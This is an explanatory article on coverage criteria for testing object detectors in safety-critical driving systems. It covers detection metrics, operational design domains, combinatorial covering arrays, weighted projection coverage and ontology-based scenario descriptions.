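# Test coverage criteria for learned object detection in safety-critical systems

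## Object detectors, test sets and the idea of coverage

An object detector is a trained neural network that finds objects in an image, draws a rectangular box around each one and attaches a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car". Automated vehicles rely on detectors to identify what is on the road ahead, and a car may not brake for a pedestrian its detector misses. Developers cannot test a detector on every image a camera might deliver, so they use a finite test set. A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what this set must contain, such as images in every kind of weather. Coverage is the share of the listed items that the set contains. Software engineers have used the idea since the 1960s, but it has to be adapted for neural networks.

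### Boxes, matches and misses

An object detector outputs a list of detections for each image. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) defines a detection as a box, a class label and a score for the detector's confidence in that label. The raw list contains many near-duplicates, so non-maximum suppression removes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. A confidence threshold then discards detections with low scores.

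To mark the result, testers need labels, which are boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A predicted box hardly ever agrees with a drawn one to the pixel. Testers therefore measure the overlap between a predicted box $b$ and a labelled box $g$ by their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(b\cap g)}{\mathrm{area}(b\cup g)}$$

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted left by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, the usual threshold for counting a detection as correct.

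*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical matching procedure. It takes the detections in order of score, highest first, and compares each with the labelled object it overlaps most. If their IoU is at least 0.5 and the object has not already been matched, the detection is a true positive. Otherwise it is a false positive, or false alarm. Labelled objects left unmatched are false negatives, here called misses. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as common IoU thresholds. A box that is off by half its width has an IoU of one third, so the object counts as found at 0.25 but missed at 0.5. Testers seldom report true negatives, because there is no natural way to count the places in an image where a detector correctly drew no box.

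Three ratios follow from the counts, with TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}$$

Raising the confidence threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested F2DNet, a pedestrian detection network, on images from European cities with 194,909 labelled pedestrians. It missed 3.6% of them when they kept every box, 11.4% at a threshold of 0.25, 20.1% at 0.5 and 39.5% at 0.75. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold. Pedestrian detection researchers usually report a log-average miss rate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, chosen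 to allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, nearly all of them photographed by day.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Night | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

The detector's overall recall is 94.1%, but at night it misses four out of five pedestrians. A slice is the set of images, or of objects in them, that share a condition, such as night-time. A detector can perform badly on a small slice without lowering its overall recall much.

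The numbers in the table are invented, but real detectors show such gaps too, usually narrower ones. On CityPersons, a standard pedestrian dataset, Feifel and colleagues list F2DNet with a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on the "reasonable" subset (people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible) and 32.6% on people who are less visible than that. The usual benchmark figure covers only the reasonable subset, so it leaves out the less visible people. Feifel and colleagues object that the subset's rule can also exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. They estimate that a car at 30 km/h needs 22 metres to stop, a distance at which a pedestrian is about 190 pixels tall in these images, and they want evaluation to concentrate on people that close.

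Darkness has a smaller effect where researchers have measured it. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), two detectors without night-time adaptation went from 14% by day to 20% at night and from 15% to 19%. Other gaps are harder to predict when drawing up a list of test conditions. Across eight detectors, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint of the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, against about 5 points for a hidden eye, ear or nose. The miss rate was also 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind.

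### The operational design domain and the test set

Such a list usually starts from the operational design domain (ODD). The ISO (2023) standard for road vehicles describes the ODD as the specific conditions, static and dynamic, within which a driving system is designed to function. A pedestrian detector's ODD might be city streets at speeds up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not snow. Aviation engineers use the term for the network as well as the aircraft, so the ODD also defines the inputs on which the network has to work.

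A test set consists of labelled images that developers keep out of training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes test subsets that developers build specifically to evaluate performance across scenarios or operational design domains (ODDs). A common shortcut is to split one large collection at random into a training part and a test part. The test part then has the same gaps as the collection. If the camera car was never driven in rain, neither part contains rain, and no score on the test part will reveal the omission.

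*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between completeness and representativeness. A dataset is complete if it spans the ODD, including its combinations of conditions, and representative if it follows the distribution specified for the ODD. The invented test set above contains both day and night, so it is complete with respect to light. Whether it is representative depends on how often the vehicle will drive after dark.

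### Coverage as a ratio

In its general form the measure is simple:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of required items that the test set contains}}{\text{number of required items}}$$

The same group applies this to an ODD in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). They divide the range of each parameter into bins, form every combination of bins, remove the combinations that are physically impossible or not critical, and count how many of the rest contain at least one data point. They require 100% coverage.

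A coverage figure is meaningful only alongside the list of combinations it was calculated from. With three kinds of weather and two of light there are six combinations, and a test set that contains five of them has 83% coverage. Adding whether the pedestrian is fully or partly visible makes twelve combinations, of which the same images may contain only seven, or 58%. In practice the number of combinations grows quickly. For a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, Stefani and colleagues divided four flight parameters into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, which gives over six million combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of data could cover less than a third of these even if every row fell into a different combination, so they tried to rule some combinations out.

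### Where the idea comes from

In ordinary software, the items that tests must cover are pieces of the program. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) is a guide for engineers who had to satisfy DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time. It calls coverage "a measure, not a method or a test", which testers use to decide when to stop because they cannot run every possible input.

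The weakest form of coverage is statement coverage, which requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which a single test executes every statement but would not reveal that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Branch coverage, called decision coverage in aviation, requires tests that make each decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests that show each condition inside a decision changing the outcome on its own. The decision "A or B" illustrates the difference, with TF standing for a test in which A is true and B is false.

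| Criterion | Sufficient tests | Wrong code that these tests would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision coverage | TF, FF | A alone |
| Condition/decision coverage (each condition and the decision take both values) | TT, FF | A alone; B alone; A and B |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | A or B, but not both |
| Every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | none |

For a decision with $n$ inputs, MC/DC needs at least $n+1$ tests in general, while trying every combination needs $2^n$. Some decisions in avionics code have 36 inputs. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination for one of these would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could be achieved with 37 tests. DO-178B required statement coverage at its three most critical software levels, decision coverage at the top two and MC/DC at the very top.

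Aviation engineers write their tests from the requirements, not to reach these figures, and then measure which code the tests left unexecuted. A gap means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code is unneeded. Tests written from the code could never expose a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

### Code coverage on a network

The same measures reach 100% almost at once on a neural network. The program that runs a network multiplies and adds layer by layer, executing the same lines whether the image shows a child or an empty road. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *DeepXplore* on 15 networks, including image classifiers and steering networks for self-driving cars. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of code for every network, and for most of the networks one was enough. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers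 and an avionics firm, conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that if a single test case can reach full coverage, the figure no longer separates a thorough test set from a poor one.

The reason is that a programmer writes a program's rules into its lines, whereas a network's rules lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A detector that misses the child and a detector that finds her can share every line of code. (The routines around the network, such as the one that removes duplicate boxes, are ordinary software, and code coverage is as useful there as anywhere.)

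MC/DC does no better, because it needs decisions, and whether a network has any depends on its activation function, a small formula that each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) notes that full coverage is trivial with tanh and intractable with ReLU. Tanh is a smooth curve with no branches, so there is nothing to cover. ReLU passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, which amounts to an if-statement in every neuron, and detectors have a great many neurons. It is also unclear what an engineer would gain from full coverage. Programmers give each condition in avionics code a meaning, such as "the wheels are on the ground", but nobody can enforce a meaning on a single neuron.

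Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, attribute the problem to the input. One of their examples is an accident in which a camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. The colour of the truck and the brightness of the sky are properties of the scene that don't correspond to any line of code. For coverage to be informative for a detector, the list of required items has to come from somewhere other than the code.

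### Three claims in one word

If a developer reports that a test set covers 100% of the ODD, a reader could take this to mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the tests included every listed condition, that they would probably have exposed the detector's failures, or that the detector seldom fails. A failure here is an output that breaks a test's pass rule, most often a missed object.

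Coverage alone shows only that the tests included each condition. Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered once it contains one data point, and they describe coverage as necessary for correct behaviour but no guarantee of it. They borrow the argument from research on software reliability. A test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty code, the execution corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these requirements.

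Whether the tests would have exposed a failure depends on how many images cover each item and how often the detector fails there. For the detector in the day-and-night table, a single pedestrian at night reveals the problem four times in five. In a milder failure region (a set of similar inputs on which a detector fails often) with a miss rate of 10%, the detector finds a single pedestrian nine times in ten, and a tester needs 29 independent ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. People also make the looser, comparative claim that test sets with higher coverage find more failures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a link of this kind as the assumption underlying the field. Only experiments can settle whether it holds.

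A detector's failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs in use. The detector in the table misses 5.9% of pedestrians when one in twenty appears at night. On a delivery van that encounters half its pedestrians after dark, it would miss 41%, although the coverage of day and night is 100% in both cases.

Five views of how to build a test set differ over which of these claims to pursue and how. Combinatorial testers list the conditions that matter and require every pair or triple of their values to occur in at least one test. Other engineers write a formal description of the domain, called an ontology, and require the test set to include every type of scenario it allows. Researchers who follow Pei and colleagues look for inputs that exercise as much of the network's internal activity as possible. Statistical testers prefer to draw images in the proportions the detector will meet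 in use, so that they can estimate a failure rate. Others concentrate on cases where they expect the detector to fail, and judge a test set by the failures it reveals.

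## The case for covering combinations of known conditions

Combinatorial testers first list the conditions that could affect a detector. Each condition that varies, such as light, is a factor, and each of its settings, such as night, is a value. They require the test set to include every value, and also combinations of values from different factors, because a detector that works on dry nights and on rainy days may still fail on rainy nights. Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch, the car-parts maker, assume in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020) that the test set for a safety-critical application must contain all known, relevant effects. They care more about the result of each individual test than about an average score.

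The method comes from ordinary software, where Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have developed it since around 2000. Erin Lanus and Laura Freeman at Virginia Tech have since adapted it to the data used to train and test machine-learning systems. All four argue that testers don't need to cover every complete combination of conditions, which would be impossible, because few failures depend on more than a handful of conditions at once.

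### How many conditions a failure needs

The claim about failures rests on records of real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to appear. The count would be two for a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, listed the NASA figures alongside those from five other studies. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

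| Software | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

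Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software; the others arose naturally. Two conditions were enough to cause most failures in every row, and none needed more than six. However, only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions would also be so rare that it might never enter a bug database, so the absence of such failures from the table is weaker evidence than it looks.

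Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo used these numbers to argue when testing can stop. If every fault in a system needs at most $t$ conditions, then tests that include every combination of $t$ conditions will trigger every fault, so they are as good as tests of every complete combination. Kuhn and colleagues specify that each factor must have a small number of separate values and that the system's behaviour must not depend on the order of events. For a continuous quantity such as brightness, testers have to divide the range into classes and assume that the system behaves alike throughout each class, which is why the 2004 paper calls the result "pseudoexhaustive". Testers also cannot know $t$ in advance, so the paper recommends relying on the history of similar systems and suggests a $t$ of four to six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, which calls the pattern "the interaction rule",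 states that finding every defect is not guaranteed.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* extends the rule to self-driving cars. It recommends covering all combinations of five to seven factors, on the grounds that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. It classes the crash into a white truck as a four-factor failure, involving the truck's color, the bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

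But the failures in the table all come from hand-written code, and the most likely explanation for the pattern is how people write code. Kuhn and colleagues looked at 7,685 branching expressions in avionics software and found that 74% tested a single variable and 94% tested one or two. If few branches combine many variables, few bugs will depend on many variables. A detector has no such branches, so the interaction rule is a reasonable first guess there but still needs its own evidence.

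### Pairs, triples and covering arrays

Three factors with two values each, such as light (day or night), road (dry or wet) and pedestrian (near or far), have eight complete combinations. Four images are enough to include every pair of values from different factors.

| Image | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | near |
| 2 | day | wet | far |
| 3 | night | dry | far |
| 4 | night | wet | near |

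There are three ways to choose two factors and four pairs of values for each choice, which makes 12 pairs. Each image contains three pairs, and no pair occurs twice, so the four images cover all 12 pairs but only four of the eight triples. A detector that fails only on far pedestrians on wet nights would pass all four tests, because the images include each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

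The four combinations missing from the table would also cover all 12 pairs, and one of them is the far pedestrian on a wet night. Both sets reach 100% pairwise coverage, so the criterion gives a tester no reason to pick the set that exposes the fault.

Failures like this occur in practice. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, describe a fault in a medical device that needed four conditions: the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. The 2010 NIST guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more, and judges it insufficient for mission-critical software. It still compares well with what testers do otherwise. In ten commercial projects that *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports, teams using pairwise tests found 2.4 times as many defects per hour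 as teams choosing tests by hand, and 13% more in total. (One of its four authors, who ran the comparison, founded a company that sells a tool for the purpose.)

In general, a $t$-way combination is one choice of values for $t$ factors. Write $C_t$ for the set of all $t$-way combinations that can occur, and $C_t(D)$ for those that occur in at least one image of the test set $D$. Then

$$\text{coverage}_t(D)=\frac{|C_t(D)|}{|C_t|}\qquad\text{and, for } n \text{ factors with } v \text{ values each,}\qquad |C_t|=\binom{n}{t}v^t .$$

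For the four images, pairwise coverage is 12/12 and three-way coverage is 4/8. When factors have different numbers of values, the tester calculates the denominator by multiplying the numbers of values for each choice of $t$ factors and adding the products.

A covering array is a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor, in which any $t$ columns contain every combination of their values at least once. The table of four images is a covering array for $t=2$. An array can never have fewer than $v^t$ rows, since that is how many combinations a single choice of $t$ columns has to show. Kuhn and colleagues give the growth as proportional to

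$$v^t\log n .$$

The method is practical because the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. A machine with 20 controls and ten settings for each has $10^{20}$ complete combinations, yet 180 tests can cover every pair of settings, because each test contains 190 pairs. With ten two-valued factors, 13 tests cover every triple, compared with 1,024 tests for every complete combination.

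The number of tests therefore grows much faster with $t$ than with the number of factors. With six values per factor, an array needs at least 36 rows for pairs, 1,296 for four-way combinations and 46,656 for six-way ones. A computer can run 46,656 tests of a program overnight, but someone has to photograph or render that many specified street scenes and label them, which may be why most of the work on images stops at pairs.

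### Gaps and impossible combinations

Test sets not built as covering arrays usually miss some combinations of values, and a single coverage percentage does not show which ones. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, describe a small test set with four two-valued factors, $a$ to $d$. It covers 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. Coverage is complete for two of the six pairs of factors, 75% for three, and 50% for $b$ and $c$. They recommend looking at the lowest figure as well as the total, because a low minimum means that testers have little evidence about at least one combination of factors.

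Tests written by careful engineers also miss combinations. The NIST group measured nearly 7,500 tests that engineers had written by judgement for a NASA spacecraft and found that they did not cover even every pair of conditions. The group also cites an analysis of hand-written tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation, which covered an average of 78.6% of pairs, 57% of triples and 13% of six-way combinations.

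Some combinations cannot occur, such as a car driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. Testers rule these out with constraints, dropping a combination from the coverage denominator if no complete scene that satisfies the constraints contains it. Constraints can also express the limits of the operational design domain, for instance by excluding snow.

Each combination that a constraint excludes raises the coverage figure, so a poorly chosen constraint can hide a gap. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads under sunny ones, but never snow in sunshine. Snow in sunshine counts as missing if testers assume that a car may encounter it, but is excluded if they assume that the data already contain every combination that matters.

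### The Bosch test set

Gladisch and colleagues used the method to produce images. In their scene, a child steps into the road in front of an approaching car at a junction with traffic lights. The scene follows the pedestrian and cyclist tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme.

The starting point is a domain model, a table of factors and values that experts draw up. This one has ten factors. Seven describe the surroundings, including the time of day, haze or fog, the street's condition, rain, and reflections on the road. The other three describe whether the person is an adult or a child, whether they are a pedestrian, jogger or cyclist, and whether their contrast with the background is high or low. Together the factors allow 11,520 complete combinations. A constraint that wet or icy streets always show reflections removes 2,304 of these, leaving 9,216. The same constraint removes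 only two of the 323 pairs of values (wet without reflections, and icy without reflections), leaving 321.

They then passed the model to PICT, an open-source program that generates covering arrays. It produced 21 tests that contain all 321 pairs. This is one more than the minimum, because the street's condition has five values and the time of day has four, and each of those 20 pairings needs its own test. Covering all triples took 73 tests, all four-way combinations took 210, and all six-way combinations took 1,224.

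Each test at this stage is only a description, such as a cloudy day with a dry street, shadows, and a child on foot who stands out from the background. Someone still has to render a matching image in a simulator or send a camera crew to capture one. Testers can also start from scenes they already have. Eight existing scenes contained 175 of the 321 pairs, and PICT covered the remaining 146 with 15 more tests, for a total of 23.

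For comparison, Gladisch and colleagues drew tests at random from the same model, 100 times for each size of set.

| Tests | Pairs missing, random set | Pairs missing, generated set |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 28.5 | 0 |
| 50 | about 3.2 | – |
| 100 | usually 0, sometimes 1 or 2 | – |

A random set of 21 tests reached about 91% coverage without any planning, but closing the last few gaps took roughly five times as many tests as a covering array. The random draws were meant to imitate a camera car on untargeted drives, but they overstate the coverage it would achieve. The numbers of missing pairs match what one would expect if every value were equally likely, in which case an icy street at night appears once in 20 draws. On real roads it might appear in one image in a thousand. A fleet would then need about 3,000 independent images to have a 95% chance of recording one.

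The method also scales to much larger models. For a description of roads and lanes with 15 factors and 1.8 trillion complete combinations, PICT covered all 6,604 pairs with 420 tests. The group then added a 16th factor, road friction, with four values. The number of complete combinations quadrupled, but a new array still had 420 tests. Keeping the old tests, all with normal friction, required 63 more. When the group instead gave the old tests random friction values, most trials needed no additional tests. A developer who learns late that a condition matters can therefore extend a test set without starting again.

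Finally, they audited two public driving datasets, Cityscapes and A2D2. Neither had detailed records of weather or light, so they used the types of object that people had marked in each picture, such as buses, as factors. A factor was "true" for a picture if at least 50 pixels belonged to that type of object.

| Dataset | Pictures | Factors | Pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
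| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

In Cityscapes, 2,307 ordinary pictures did not cover all the pairs, although 13 well-chosen ones would. The audit showed that the validation pictures contain no tunnels, which is useful, but much of the shortfall is less informative. Three of the 34 labels have the same value in every training picture. The camera car is always visible, for example, and licence plates are never marked. A label that never changes misses half its pairs with every other label. These three account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be about 98%. A low figure may therefore reflect the choice of factors more than the streets in the pictures.

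The results of all these experiments are coverage figures and set sizes. Gladisch and colleagues do not report how many failures a detector produced on the 21 tests or on the random sets, so their work shows that pairwise test sets can be small, but not how many failures they find.

### Comparing two datasets

A tester often wants to know what one dataset contains that another lacks: whether the test set goes beyond the training data, or whether a new city differs from the old one. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for this, set-difference coverage. For datasets $A$ and $B$ it is the share of the $t$-way combinations in $A$ that are absent from $B$:

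$$\text{SDCC}_t(A\setminus B)=\frac{|C_t(A)\setminus C_t(B)|}{|C_t(A)|}$$

Suppose the training images of pedestrians show every combination of road condition and distance, but only by day. They contain eight of the 12 pairs in the earlier example and lack night with dry, wet, near and far. If $A$ is the set of four test images, which contain all 12 pairs, and $B$ is the training set, the difference is 4/12, or one third. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives zero, because the test images contain every pair in the training images. A low value is good when $A$ represents the conditions where the model will work and $B$ is the data it learned from.

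The group's main example concerns aircraft in overhead images of California. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) reports that a classifier trained on images from Southern California did worse when moved to Northern California without retraining, while one trained in the north lost no performance when moved south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. The results are consistent with this difference in coverage, but the example compares only two regions, which may also differ in other ways.

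Lanus and Freeman also describe two results that are more direct. Adding a few images from the new region to the training data raised accuracy more when the researchers chose them by set difference than when they chose the same number at random. On a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a model performed better on test images whose combinations all occurred in training than on images with new combinations. A tester can use this result to build one test set with only combinations from training and another with new combinations.

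All these figures are misleading if they include conditions that make no difference or leave out ones that do. Lanus, Freeman and others choose factors by experiment. They remove one combination of conditions from the training data, train a new model, and compare its results on test images with and without that combination. Everything else about the training, including the amount of data, stays the same. On satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. The procedure needs a new model for every combination, which takes a lot of computation for a large detector, and it can only rank conditions that are already recorded.

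### Requiring more than one image

Under the plain $t$-way criterion, a single image is enough to cover a combination. This works well for ordinary software, where a given input usually produces the same failure every time, but less well for a detector. Two images of distant pedestrians at night can differ in many ways that the factors don't capture, and the detector may find one person and miss the other.

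Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by setting quotas. Experts give each value of each factor a whole-number weight according to its importance. The quota for a combination $c$ is the product of its weights, $w(c)=\prod_i W_i(c_i)$. If $n_c(D)$ is the number of images in $D$ that contain $c$, then $k$-projection coverage is

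$$\text{cov}^k(D)=\frac{\sum_{c}\min\bigl(n_c(D),\,w(c)\bigr)}{\sum_{c}w(c)}$$

where the sums run over all allowed combinations of $k$ factors. Images beyond a combination's quota add nothing, so a thousand sunny days cannot make up for a missing wet night. With every weight equal to 1, the formula reduces to ordinary $t$-way coverage with $t=k$.

If night has a weight of 3 and wet a weight of 2 in the example, and the other weights stay at 1, the set needs six images of wet nights, three of dry nights, two of wet days and one of a dry day. Adding the quotas for the other two pairs of factors brings the total to 26. The four images meet 12 of these, so their coverage drops from 100% to 46%. A set of twelve well-chosen images would restore it to 100%.

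The quota depends on how testers combine the weights as well as on their size. Cheng and colleagues also allow testers to add the weights or take the larger one, which would lower the quota for wet nights from six to five or three, respectively. They give no method for deriving a weight from a failure rate. Exposing the 10% miss rate discussed earlier would take a quota of 29, and weights based on experts' sense of "importance" may produce a very different number.

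The quotas keep the amount of required data manageable. Twenty factors with three values each have about 3.5 billion complete combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. Finding the best next image is harder, because Cheng and colleagues prove that for triples even deciding whether one new image could raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Their program uses a standard optimiser to choose each new image and adds one at a time.

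The trial used a detector for cars ahead and six factors: the weather, whether the lane curves, the number of lanes, the current lane, whether there is a car in front, and whether there is an oncoming car. The program started from five existing images and specified six more, which a driving simulator rendered. Together, the 11 images covered every possible pair of factor values. All the weights were 1, so the trial did not use the quotas. It also does not include a count of the detector's failures.

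### How often each combination appears

Quotas set a minimum, while more recent work looks at the whole distribution, mainly in training data. Lanus and Freeman point out that early coverage measures recorded only whether a combination was present, although a model that learns statistically also depends on how often each combination appears in its training data. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the frequency of combinations in an open dataset, then made some of them rarer or more common to test the effect on several classical machine-learning algorithms. As the data became more skewed, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard feature-importance scores did not predict which skews would matter, and adding data did not always repair the effect. The study is a pilot and did not involve a detector, but it counts against the assumption that evening out the combinations in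 a training set must help.

Frequency also matters when testers look for the cause of a failure. In deterministic software, a combination that occurs in even one passing test cannot be sufficient to cause the failure, so engineers can strike it off the list of suspects. A detector that finds one far pedestrian on a wet night has not cleared that combination. Kuhn and colleagues therefore allow a threshold $T$ for systems that do not behave the same way every time. A combination $x$ stays under suspicion if

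$$\text{occurrences in failing tests}(x) > T\times\text{occurrences in passing tests}(x).$$

If far pedestrians on wet nights appear in 12 failing tests and three passing ones, that combination remains suspect at $T=3$. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* lists a later extension, combinatorial frequency differencing, which compares how often combinations occur in two classes of data.

In aviation, Stefani and colleagues check that a dataset is representative, one parameter at a time, before they check that it is complete. They use this order because correcting a distribution means adding data, which changes the mix of combinations and would invalidate an earlier completeness check. Filling gaps with a covering array can also upset the proportions established in the first check, because the array includes rare combinations far more often than they occur in use (half of the four example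 images show night). Their procedure restarts whenever data must be added, and developers may have to repeat it several times.

Others combine several kinds of coverage in one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), which concerns driving simulation, sorts each simulated drive by six features, among them the operating conditions, the type of interaction between road users and the kind of failure that resulted. Its score is

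$$\text{Cov}=\alpha\sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d+(1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$$

where $\text{Cov}_d$ is the coverage of feature $d$ alone, the weights $w_d$ add up to 1, and $\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$ is the coverage of selected pairs of features. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With $\alpha=0.5$, a test set that contains every single value but only 60% of the selected pairs scores 80%, the same as one with 80% of each. Because the kind of failure is one of the six features, the score also depends on what the system under test did, and a system that never fails leaves some of the listed items uncovered.

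## The case for covering described scenarios

A table of factors shows which conditions hold in an image, but it can leave out how the objects relate to each other. If the table's columns are "child present" and "parked van present", a child standing in plain view beside a van gets the same row as a child stepping out from behind one, half hidden. A detector is more likely to miss the half-hidden child, and the car has less time to stop for her.

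The tester could handle this case by adding a column for "child partly hidden", but a street may contain three objects or thirty, and each may hide, follow or stand beside any other. Recording five such relations between every ordered pair of ten objects would take 450 columns. Instead, engineers who prefer described scenarios list the kinds of objects in the operational design domain and the ways they can relate. They require the test set to include every type of scene that this description allows.

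### Ontologies and layers

Such a description is called an ontology. Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) list its parts in *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*. Concepts, or classes, are kinds of thing arranged in a hierarchy, in which a van is a vehicle and a child is a person. Relations connect concepts, as when a vehicle hides a person. Attributes add details such as a van's colour. Axioms are rules about what can be true, such as that nothing is both ahead of and behind the same car. Individuals are the particular things in one scene, such as this van and this child. Engineers write the ontology in a machine-readable language so that a program can generate scenes from it and reject any that break a rule.

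Automated-driving engineers usually sort a scenario's contents into layers. Zipfl and colleagues describe an ontology with five layers. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model with a sixth layer for digital information.

| Layer | Contents | In an example street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | one lane each way, with a parking strip |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure | a speed-limit sign |
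| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | no roadworks |
| 4 | Objects, still or moving | a parked van, a child |
| 5 | Environment | dry, late afternoon |
| 6 | Digital information | none |

The layers are a useful checklist, but a flat list of factors could also be organized by them. An ontology adds the relations between factors, which often cross layers, as when a low sun (layer 5) is directly behind a traffic light (layer 2).

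How much detail an ontology needs depends on the system under test. Zipfl and colleagues rank ontologies from fine to coarse: physical properties, geometry, relations, and meaning alone. Many of the ontologies they review are for planning a car's next move and contain relations such as "has right of way". One built for describing and creating images also includes light sources, colours and pedestrians' clothes. Testers of object detectors need these details because a detector can miss a pedestrian whose clothes match the background, just as it can miss one hidden behind a van.

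### From a description to an image

A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events. Engineers write scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in a sentence, such as "a child steps out from behind a parked van." A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a van 5 to 40 metres ahead and a child moving at 0.5 to 3 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a simulator can run it. Functional and logical scenarios are abstract because each stands for a set of concrete ones.

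To choose the concrete values, some engineers divide each range into classes, as combinatorial testers do, and take one representative value or the extreme values from each class. Others pass the ontology to a program that builds covering arrays. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (2023) treats the choice as a search problem.

The concrete scene then has to become a picture. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translates each relation into a line of Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. "Near", for instance, becomes a requirement that two objects be between 10 and 16 metres apart. The simulator CARLA can then render the result. The self-driving company Nuro also uses generated pictures. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene, made from a description in ordinary language, that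 fills a gap in coverage.

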